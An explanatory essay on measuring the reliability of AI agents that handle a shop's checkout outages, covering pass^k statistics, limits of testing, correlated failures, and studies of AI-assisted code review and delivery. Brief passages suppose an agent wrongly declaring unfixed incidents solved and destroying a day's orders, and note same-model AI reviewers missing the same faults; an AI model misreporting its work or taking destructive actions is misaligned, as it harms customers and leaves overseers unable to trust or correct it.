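The formula p^k applies to one task at a time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that applying it to an average over many tasks gives a different quantity. The predictable agent has the same 90% average as the erratic one, but its pass^5, averaged over the ten kinds of fault, is 90% instead of 59%. The shop therefore needs the vendor's results for each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solved every time, sometimes or never, and the shop could sort its own past incidents the same way.

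It should also check how a published score is calculated. Grafana's *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026), which describes a test of agents on monitoring work, defines "Pass^3" as the average score over three runs. The usual definition is the chance of passing all three. The erratic agent would score 90% by Grafana's definition and 73% by the usual one.

### How consistent current agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. There were 165 problems in web research and file handling, and 26 simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a booking. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combined consistency, robustness when conditions changed, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Reliability improved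 moderately on customer service and barely at all on the other tasks. Most agents coped with technical faults such as failed tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

The scoring may explain some of the slow progress. For each task, the researchers measure consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a new model raises the success rate on a hard task from 10% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the new model is better. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but the owner of a checkout needs both. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the current generation.

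Other tests this year also showed a gap between occasional and repeated success. Grafana ran 29 model configurations three times on each of 63 tasks. Many solved a task at least once, but far fewer did so consistently. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents never solved a task three times out of three. In another, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none, much like the predictable agent.

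Training can make a model more consistent. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training, using 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the kind of business, but its chance of solving a task at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do.

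### From a success rate to minutes of downtime

To judge whether a success rate is good enough, the shop has to convert it into downtime. Suppose the checkout has four full outages a month. The agent ends 65% of them in 10 minutes, a success rate close to the best in the tests by Fu and colleagues. The rest pass to an engineer and last 60 minutes. Expected downtime is then:

4 × (0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 60) = 4 × (6.5 + 21) = 110 minutes a month

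If an engineer handled all four outages at 60 minutes each, the total would be 240 minutes, so the agent cuts the shop's downtime by more than half. But 110 minutes is still about two and a half times the 43.2 minutes that a 99.9% target allows. The table shows what happens if the shop halves one input and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Expected downtime per month |
|---|---|
| No change | 110 minutes |
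| Agent's repairs take 5 minutes, not 10 | 97 minutes |
| Agent fails in 17.5% of outages, not 35% | 75 minutes |
| Outages passed to an engineer last 30 minutes, not 60 | 68 minutes |
| Two outages a month, not four | 55 minutes |

The number of outages matters most because it multiplies everything else. Limiting each outage to half the customers would help as much as halving the number of outages, if the shop counts failed orders rather than minutes. A faster agent helps least, because even if it repaired faults instantly, the outages it couldn't fix would still cause 84 minutes of downtime. To meet the target through the agent's success rate alone, the shop would need to raise it from 65% to 98.4%.

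Expected downtime is an average, but the shop has to meet its target every month. Four outages of 10 minutes each fit within the budget, but if the agent fails in one of them, the total is 90 minutes. In a month with four outages, the shop therefore meets its target only if the agent succeeds in all four. The chance of that is 0.65^4, or 18%, which is pass^k again, with k equal to the number of outages in the month.

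The calculation also assumes that the agent hands over the incidents it can't fix. If it wrongly declared them solved, and they lasted 120 minutes as a result, expected downtime would rise to 194 minutes.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent meets the 98.4% requirement, which means failing in no more than 1.6% of outages. The shop can calculate how many outages in a row the agent would have to handle without failing to support that claim.

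If an agent fails each trial with probability q, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The shop can therefore rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

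q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. With one failure, the same claim would need about 4,700 trials. After a pilot of 20 incidents without a failure, the upper bound is still about 14%. Common formulas for the margin of error can hide this uncertainty, because they give a margin of zero when every attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a zero margin doesn't show that the agent will always succeed.

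To support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below 1.6%, the shop needs to see it handle nearly 190 outages in a row without a failure. At four outages a month, that takes almost four years. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 60 years. Routine work provides evidence much faster. If the agent deploys 30 changes a night, it reaches 3,000 in 100 nights, so the shop could soon know a lot about how it handles ordinary releases but very little about how it handles a major outage.

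*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached similarly discouraging figures by a different method. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). After one month without failure, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of a further year without failure is 1 in 13.

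### When the record counts for less than it seems

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that nothing important changes between them. Repeated runs of the same test aren't independent, because the agent isn't facing a new incident. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that tried 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating all 400 attempts as separate evidence gave its average score a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks raised that to 7.3 points. Similarly, a vendor that runs 20 incidents 150 times each has 3,000 trials but evidence about only 20 incidents.

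Systems can also fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another probably will too.

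Copies of the same AI model are likely to have even more in common than programs written by different people. Suppose the shop uses one agent to check another's repairs, and each misses 10% of faults. Only 1% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but 10% would if they ran on the same model and missed the same faults, so the second agent would catch nothing the first had missed. Using different models should help, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed on different tasks in Incident-Arena, but the shop would have to measure how much. Combining the records of 300 shops that use the same agent has a similar weakness, because one misleading log message could lead the agent to make the same mistake in all of them.

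After a model update, the record describes an agent that the shop no longer runs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can add a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the extra training improved the Qwen model on 291 tasks but made it worse on 126. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, but a higher average doesn't mean that an agent still handles everything it used to. The shop can replay its old incidents after each update to look for such losses, but that doesn't restore its four-year record, and the vendor will almost certainly replace the model before another four years have passed.

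The checkout also changes, so a record from before the voucher release contains no evidence about voucher faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so another shop's good record may not apply to this one either.

Averages also hide rare disasters. The shop takes $5,000 a minute, so when the agent fails to end an outage, the extra 50 minutes of downtime cost $250,000 in sales. If that happens in 35% of outages, the average cost is $87,500 per outage. If the agent also destroys a full day's orders, worth $7.2 million, in 1% of outages, the expected loss nearly doubles, rising by $72,000 per outage, but the success rate falls by only one percentage point. With 48 outages a year, the shop would have a 62% chance of getting through the first year without seeing this happen. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their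 overall score for this reason and report it separately.

### Claims that testing can't support

Some reliability claims would take too long to test. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

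Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause errors most often show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

A team also can't avoid this problem by having three versions of the software vote on each answer. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. In Butler and Finelli's example, two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, so a team that assumed independence would think its system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

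A 99.9% target for a checkout is much less demanding. Four outages a month is one every 180 hours, which testing can easily measure. But if the shop wants to rule out a disaster, it has the same problem as with the aircraft. To be 95% confident that the agent would destroy the order records less than once a century, the shop would need about 300 years of operation without such a loss.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that acts rarely but is quick to test. If the aircraft software received only one input a month, and testing each input took a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days instead of a million years. An incident agent also acts rarely, so simulated incidents could provide evidence much faster than real ones. But each simulation takes minutes or hours, and it has to resemble a real outage. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,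 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test system, and the program that checks whether results are correct, can be trusted.

### What can add to a test record

Littlewood and Strigini also deny setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence its owners can collect. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in all of them.

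For the shop, the most useful extra evidence comes from limiting what the agent can do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

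If the agent's permissions prevent it from deleting orders, the shop needs evidence that the permissions work, rather than 300 years of evidence that the agent won't try to delete one. An engineer can start collecting that evidence in an afternoon by trying to delete a test order with the agent's credentials. The permission system could still have a fault, but it is much simpler than an AI model and easier to examine.

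A formal proof can go further and show that no sequence of permitted commands deletes an order. But a proof applies to a description of the system, and that description may be wrong. PocketOS's founder didn't know that his access token could delete data, so a proof based on his understanding of it would not have shown that the data was safe. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

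Long use by many customers can support stronger claims than any test before release. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. A large outage followed on 15 January 1990. The good record was evidence of reliability, but it hadn't ruled out a rare and serious failure.

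A vendor's past successes are limited evidence that its next agent will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method's next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts, if nothing was known about the method beforehand. If a vendor's first five agents were all reliable, its sixth would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance of being reliable, assuming it was similar to the others. They found that combining such a history with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

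Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, so the shop has to decide exactly what it is claiming. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A better claim is that this version of the agent ends at least 98.4% of full outages within 10 minutes and has no permission to delete orders. Past incidents are evidence for the success rate, and the engineer's attempted deletion is evidence about the permissions. When the vendor replaces the model, the shop needs new evidence of the success rate, but its evidence about the permissions still holds.

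## Speed, review and stability in AI-assisted teams

The shop's downtime depends most on how many outages it has, and most outages follow a change to the software. AI lets a team make far more changes. Suppose the shop deploys 100 changes a month and has four outages, three caused by those changes and one by a failed machine. Its change failure rate, the share of deployed changes that need a fix or a rollback, is 3%. If AI doubles the number of changes and the team is just as careful as before, so that the rate stays at 3%, the shop will have seven outages a month. To stay at four, it would have to halve the rate to 1.5%.

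In an AI-assisted team, AI does a substantial part of writing, reviewing or operating the software, but it rarely speeds up every stage equally. Before the voucher code reached customers, a developer wrote it, a colleague reviewed it, software tested it, and the team deployed it. If AI speeds up only the writing, code piles up waiting for review.

### From written code to released software

Developers save their work in commits, each a set of related edits with a short description. When the work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the edits and merge them into the shared code. Some projects then publish a release, a numbered, packaged version with a list of changes.

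In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

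| Measure | Level after adopting all three, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Extra code helps more when it can easily replace that effort, and economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, extra code doesn't help without extra effort. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, fairly close to zero.

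A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows what 0.25 means. If code and effort have equal weight, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code without adding effort raises output to 1.21, and no amount of extra code alone can raise it above 1.26. Doubling both doubles the output. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the full model also limits how much code alone can raise output.

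The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 doesn't mean that most of the new code is stuck in a queue, because some of that code may be longer than necessary and developers may throw more of it away. Releases are also a crude measure of progress. A project with monthly releases will still publish one a month if each contains twice as much. The shop deploys its checkout continuously and might never publish a release.

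The researchers therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose sharply on two of them, Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may take time to find new ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

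In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI could help there. Many teams now spend too much of their time on code review.

### The queue for review

Review times can rise sharply as the number of incoming pull requests nears what reviewers can handle. Suppose the shop's reviewers can handle 12 a day. If arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to approval as 1/(capacity − arrivals) days. With six arrivals a day, that is a sixth of a day, or 80 minutes in an eight-hour day. At nine arrivals it doubles to 160 minutes, and at 11 it is a full day. At 12 or more, the queue tends to keep growing, and the team has to find more reviewers, review less carefully, or let some changes through without a review.

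A software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) seems to have done all three. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

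The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Both counts still rose, because the total number of pull requests had tripled. The table shows these counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
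| A person commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comments as before. An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong or approved it carelessly.

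Software filled much of the gap, with the share of pull requests that had an automated AI review rising from about 19% to 84%. An AI reviewer could well notice that the voucher code never closes its database connections, but if the same model wrote the code, it may miss the mistake again. Researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers, as He and colleagues note. A human review also leaves a second person who knows the code. Without one, the engineer on call at 03:00 may have no colleague to ask about the change.

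The extra load also affects changes written by people. At this company, after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size, pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label were no less likely than others to get a human review. However, they took about 20% longer to merge after a person first looked at them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a larger set, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The number of human review comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for pull requests without signs of AI use fell to the level of those with such signs.

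That study also found that human reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference probably comes from how these people worked before.

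### What a failed test run means

Many teams test a change automatically on a feature branch, a separate line of work where a developer can experiment, and again on the main branch, the shared code from which they deploy. CircleCI sells a service that runs these tests, and its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers more than 28 million runs from September 2025. The average number of runs per day rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's rose by only 4%. Most of the growth was on feature branches.

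| Change in runs per day from a year earlier | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +97% | +85% | +26% |

CircleCI concludes that most teams struggle to get AI-written changes into their shared code, and that fewer than one team in 20 can absorb the extra work without slowing down. The first conclusion fits the evidence from code review, but the second is doubtful. In the table's bottom row, total runs grew faster than runs on either kind of branch, which is impossible for a fixed group of teams if every run is on one kind or the other. CircleCI probably ranked teams separately for each column, so the teams that experimented most may not be the ones that merged most.

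In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley also questions CircleCI's average duration of six seconds for the top group's runs, because he can't think of a meaningful test that finishes so quickly. He still finds the bottleneck credible for most teams. He also warns that the averages may be distorted by one very large user, which made 3.8 million runs over the 28 days, or 13% of all the runs in the data. The median of 4% is therefore a much better guide to what happened at an ordinary company than the average of 59%.

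The report's most alarming figure is the 70.8% success rate for runs on the main branch, the lowest in more than five years. But a run can fail without affecting customers. If an automated test had found the connection leak before the voucher release, CircleCI would have counted a failure, but customers would have noticed nothing. A team could even raise its success rate by deleting its strictest tests, which would make outages more likely.

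Failed runs can still block everyone else's changes. The median team took 59 minutes to get its main branch working again. If the shop's checkout failed while the main branch was broken, and the team could deploy only from that branch, a 59-minute wait would exceed the monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes. The team could still roll back to the previous version, so a tested rollback is more valuable when the main branch is broken.

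CircleCI has a commercial interest in the problem its report describes. Powell and Schmitt (2026), who wrote the report, work on CircleCI's content and marketing, and they say the consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored it. The report ends by offering CircleCI's own product as the remedy. It also attributes the growth in runs to AI, but its method doesn't separate AI-written changes from others. The raw counts are still useful because they come from records of what teams did, not their opinions.

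The success rate then rose to 76.7% in the second quarter, according to a July update (CircleCI, 2026), but was still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. Runs on feature branches were up 7.7% from a year earlier, while runs on the main branch were flat.

### Stability after deployment

None of these counts measures how often a change fails once customers are using it. The best-known evidence on that comes from DORA, a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on answers nearly 5,000 people gave in June and July 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

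DORA groups its measures of software delivery into two factors:

- Throughput combines how long a change takes to reach production, how often the team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment.
- Instability combines the change failure rate with the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to an incident in production.

In the *DORA 2025* survey, people who used AI more reported higher throughput and higher instability. The previous year's survey had linked AI to higher instability but lower throughput, so teams may have learned to work faster with AI without learning to prevent the instability. Harvey (2025), who leads the DORA programme, writes in the report that the gain often came with reduced stability where a team's foundations weren't solid. In an interview with TechTarget, he described the improvements as clear but not huge.

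DORA found that instability went with worse product performance and more burnout, and that these links were no weaker among people who used more AI. This is evidence against the argument that instability matters less if AI also helps teams fix faults quickly.

The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. A team with many incidents might turn to AI because it is short of time. A manager who demands faster delivery might cause both heavy AI use and careless releases. DORA tries to compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but it can adjust only for differences it measured. It also surveyed people at a single point in time.

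People also misjudge their own work. DORA cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI slowed developers down by 19% while they believed it had made them 20% faster. This kind of error weakens DORA's throughput result more than its instability result. DORA's measure of AI use includes how much people trust AI's output, and enthusiasts might well describe their teams too favourably. That would make throughput look higher and instability look lower, but DORA found higher instability.

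The survey is also old for this subject. At the time, 61% of respondents said they never used AI as an agent that works with little supervision. The results therefore mostly describe people who asked a chatbot for help or accepted suggested code, and may not apply to a team whose agents open their own pull requests.

The company that He and colleagues studied had moved much further, with AI labels on about 90% of its pull requests by April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and the share that developers merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%. This appears to contradict DORA's finding.

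But a steady revert rate can still mean more failures, as the shop's steady 3% did. He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers also opened 2.6 times as many pull requests to fix bugs, though some of these may have fixed old problems that nobody had found time for. The researchers, who could link a fix to a change only by author, date and project, found no sign that developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them.

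Reverts are also a poor measure of outages. The shop might respond to a faulty release by turning off the vouchers or deploying a small fix, neither of which would count as a revert. A developer might also revert a harmless change because it was no longer needed. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss incidents, and conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Their study had good records but didn't count production failures, while the survey that asked about those failures relied on memory and judgment.

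### Problems that build up in the code

Some damage appears too slowly for a revert rate to capture. If an agent puts the voucher logic in five places instead of one, the code works until someone changes the voucher rules a year later and misses one of the copies.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this kind of slow damage in open-source projects. They compared 806 projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, developers on the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as the researchers would have expected without Cursor, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

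The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from software that checks code for likely problems rose by about 30%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 42%. Neither figure measures failures. Much of the rise came with the projects' growth, because more code produces more warnings, but among projects of similar size and activity, Cursor users' code was still about 9% more complex.

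Complex code is also slower to change. The researchers estimate that when a project's complexity doubles, the number of lines that developers add in the next month falls by about 65%. Added complexity could therefore help explain why Cursor's early speed gains faded, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the researchers' estimate, complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gains, and it rose by far less. They suspect that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects whose developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings kept some of their extra speed, which supports this explanation.

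The researchers identified Cursor users by these settings files, so they couldn't tell how much each project used the tool. AI models and Cursor have improved a lot since then, and a current agent might write simpler code. The study's method of following the code for months is more durable than its results, because a team that looks only at its first few weeks with a new tool could mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one.

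### Why the measurements disagree

Depending on the study, AI makes developers slower, makes no lasting difference, or more than doubles their output. Part of the variation comes from how output is measured. Demirer and colleagues found that the same people produced 17 times as much with AI when output was counted in lines of code, but 1.3 times as much when it was counted in releases. A company that counts pull requests should expect a larger gain than one that counts finished features.

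In the company study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they adopted AI, then kept climbing to about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. In the Cursor study by He and colleagues, output jumped and then fell back. The company's developers had newer tools, no spending limit, and a boss who expected them to keep using AI, while an open-source volunteer who disliked Cursor could stop using it.

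The age of the code also seems to matter. At the company, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The difference may help explain why METR found that AI slowed experienced developers working on mature open-source projects. If the checkout code is ten years old, the shop's owner shouldn't expect the gains that a new product team reports.

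Estimates of how much of the change is due to AI also vary. The company's rise to 2.09 times its earlier level includes the effects of everything else that happened there over the period. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods give only about 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate isn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods are too strict because they treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so no method can fully isolate its effect.

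The company had also told its engineers that it would judge progress by the number of pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done so, since their pull requests grew larger. But nobody measured whether the additional code was useful. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

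These differences are a reason for the shop to keep its own records. Each month, it could count the changes it deployed, how many a person reviewed, how many failed in production, and how many orders it lost. If deployments double and lost orders stay the same, the faster pace hasn't visibly harmed customers. The shop couldn't tell this from the number of pull requests alone.

### What a senior engineer's approval can catch

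Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after the outages on its retail site in March 2026. It had similarly required a second reviewer after the Kiro interruption. Its internal documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes, but the company said that only one had directly involved AI.

Both descriptions could be accurate. If AI had helped Amazon's engineers make twice as many changes, outages could have doubled even if AI-assisted changes were no riskier than others. AI might also have contributed without being "directly involved". A reviewer with a long queue of AI-written changes may spend less time on a change written by a person. If that change causes an outage, an investigator will find that AI didn't help write it. Comparing the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes would therefore miss part of AI's effect.

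A senior engineer can catch mistakes that a less experienced colleague wouldn't recognise. The extra review helps most when the reviewer knows something that neither the author nor the agent does. For example, a reviewer who knew that Amazon's wiki was out of date could have stopped the engineer from acting on the agent's advice, while one who relied on the wiki would probably have agreed with the advice.

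It also helps only if the reviewer has time to use that knowledge. Suppose the shop produces 40 changes a day and has two senior engineers who can each spend two hours a day on reviews. If they must approve everything, they have six minutes per change. That may be enough to notice that a change affects payments or has no rollback plan, but it's unlikely to be enough to follow how a new feature uses the database. If they review only the four changes that could lose orders or charge customers wrongly, they have an hour for each.

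The shop then has to pick the right four. Blast radius is a better guide than whether AI wrote the code, because an error in the payment code can do more harm than a misspelt heading, whoever wrote it. Choosing by AI authorship would work poorly in a team like the one He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of changes had the AI label. It would also draw senior attention away from risky changes people wrote by hand. However, changes that look harmless can still cause outages. The voucher release was a marketing feature, and somebody sorting changes by their titles might well have rated it low-risk.

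Even someone who read the code carefully might have missed the fault. The line that should have closed each connection was missing, and a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. The leak also did no visible harm until the servers had handled ten minutes of real orders. The load test proposed in the shop's postmortem would have been a better safeguard, because an hour of realistic orders would have used up the connections whether or not anyone understood the code.

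## What would show that a team is mature

Engineering maturity is a team's demonstrated ability to foresee, detect, contain and undo the harm its changes can cause. Results from tests like the shop's load test are better evidence of that ability than the amount of AI the team uses.

### Which evidence is hard to fake

The shop's owner would learn very little by asking how many of her engineers use AI and whether they think it helps. In 2025, DORA found that 90% of technology professionals used AI at work, so using it hardly distinguishes one team from another. Engineers can also misjudge whether it helps. METR found that developers felt faster while AI was slowing them down. DORA also concluded, with 78% certainty, that developers who used more AI didn't feel the code was any less their own. But in the Anthropic trial that Osmani cites, engineers who used AI did worse on a quiz about their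 code, so people can apparently still feel that they own code they understand less well.

Counts of commits or pull requests come from records rather than memory, but a team can easily inflate them. The foreword to DORA's report describes a pilot at Adidas in which some teams became 20% to 30% more productive, as measured by commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. The numbers of commits and pull requests would also rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces.

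Delivery outcomes, such as the change failure rate and recovery time, are harder to fake because customers notice outages, but they are still easy to misread. If the shop's team splits every change in two and still has three failures a month, its change failure rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, but customers lose just as many orders. A month without outages can also be luck, since a team that averages one outage a month has about a 37% chance of having none in any given month.

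The hardest evidence to fake is an ability the team demonstrates under test, especially if somebody outside the team chooses the task and the time. Tests can also cover events that are too rare to appear in the records. A team that has never lost its database has no record of how long recovery would take, but it can find out in an afternoon whether its backups work. Outcomes still matter, because a team that passes every test but loses orders every week isn't mature.

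### Tests a team can run

The table describes four tests that would suit the shop. The team should set the time limits beforehand.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a backup into an empty database | All orders up to the agreed moment are back in time, and a test order goes through | The backup won't load, is months old, or needs a password that was stored on the lost system |
| Roll back a bad release | The old version is taking orders again in time | The old version can't read orders that the new one saved |
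| Explain a recent AI-written change without the AI | The person who approved it correctly predicts what it does when something breaks | They can only repeat the agent's description |
| Handle an incident with the agent switched off | The on-call engineer restores the service in time | Nobody knows the commands or has the access to run them |

The team should run the restore test as if the original system and everything stored on it were gone. PocketOS kept its recent backups in the same volume as its database. A test restore from that volume might have worked the week before the deletion and given the company false confidence. Someone other than the engineer who set up the backups should run the test from written instructions, then compare the restored orders with the payment company's records.

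The risky releases are those that change how the shop stores its data, so rolling back a new heading on the website proves very little. If the voucher release adds a discount to each order record, the old checkout may not be able to read those orders. The team should therefore test the rollback on a copy of the system, after placing some orders there with the new version.

For the explanation test, the owner should pick a change at random from those that could lose orders or charge customers wrongly. If the team chose, it would probably offer one it knows well. The engineer who approved the selected change gets half an hour with the code, then explains what would happen to an order if the payment company took 30 seconds to reply, and how she would turn the feature off. Because a fluent explanation can be wrong, the team then checks both answers on a copy of the system.

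The test without the agent prepares the team for losing the agent during an incident, which is quite likely to happen. The AWS outage of October 2025 took ChatGPT offline, so a single outage could stop both the checkout and the agent meant to repair it. The team can inject the same kind of fault twice, once with the agent and once without, with different engineers each time so that nobody already knows the answer. It doesn't matter much if people are slower than the agent, as long as they finish within the time limit.

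A team learns more from a failed restore test than from a passed one. After 12 monthly tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 22%, but a single failure immediately shows that the backups need work.

### Whether engineers keep the skills they need

Testing people without the agent becomes more important as the agent improves. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with whatever it can't handle, which is the hardest part of the job. But people learn to handle hard cases partly by practising on easy ones, so automation also takes away the practice they need. *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026) applies this argument to on-call engineers and adds Earl Wiener's observation that cockpit automation tends to reduce the workload when it is already low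 and increase it when it is already high.

Suppose five engineers share the shop's 48 outages a year, so each handles nearly ten. If an agent ends 65% of the outages, each engineer handles three or four a year. If the agent improves to 95%, each engineer handles about one every two years, and it will be one that even a very good agent couldn't end.

There is limited evidence that this is already happening to software engineers. In the Anthropic trial, people who let AI do the work understood less of the result, which supports one step of the argument. But the trial tested how well people understood code they had just worked on, and didn't follow experienced engineers for years to see whether they got worse at repairs. DORA found that people who used more AI rated most skills, including problem-solving and code review, about as important as other people did, but those opinions don't show whether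 anyone's skills had declined. The crew of Air France Flight 447 are a closer parallel, but flying by hand is a different skill from reading logs. The shop could collect better evidence by timing its engineers as they work without the agent, before the handover and again a year later.

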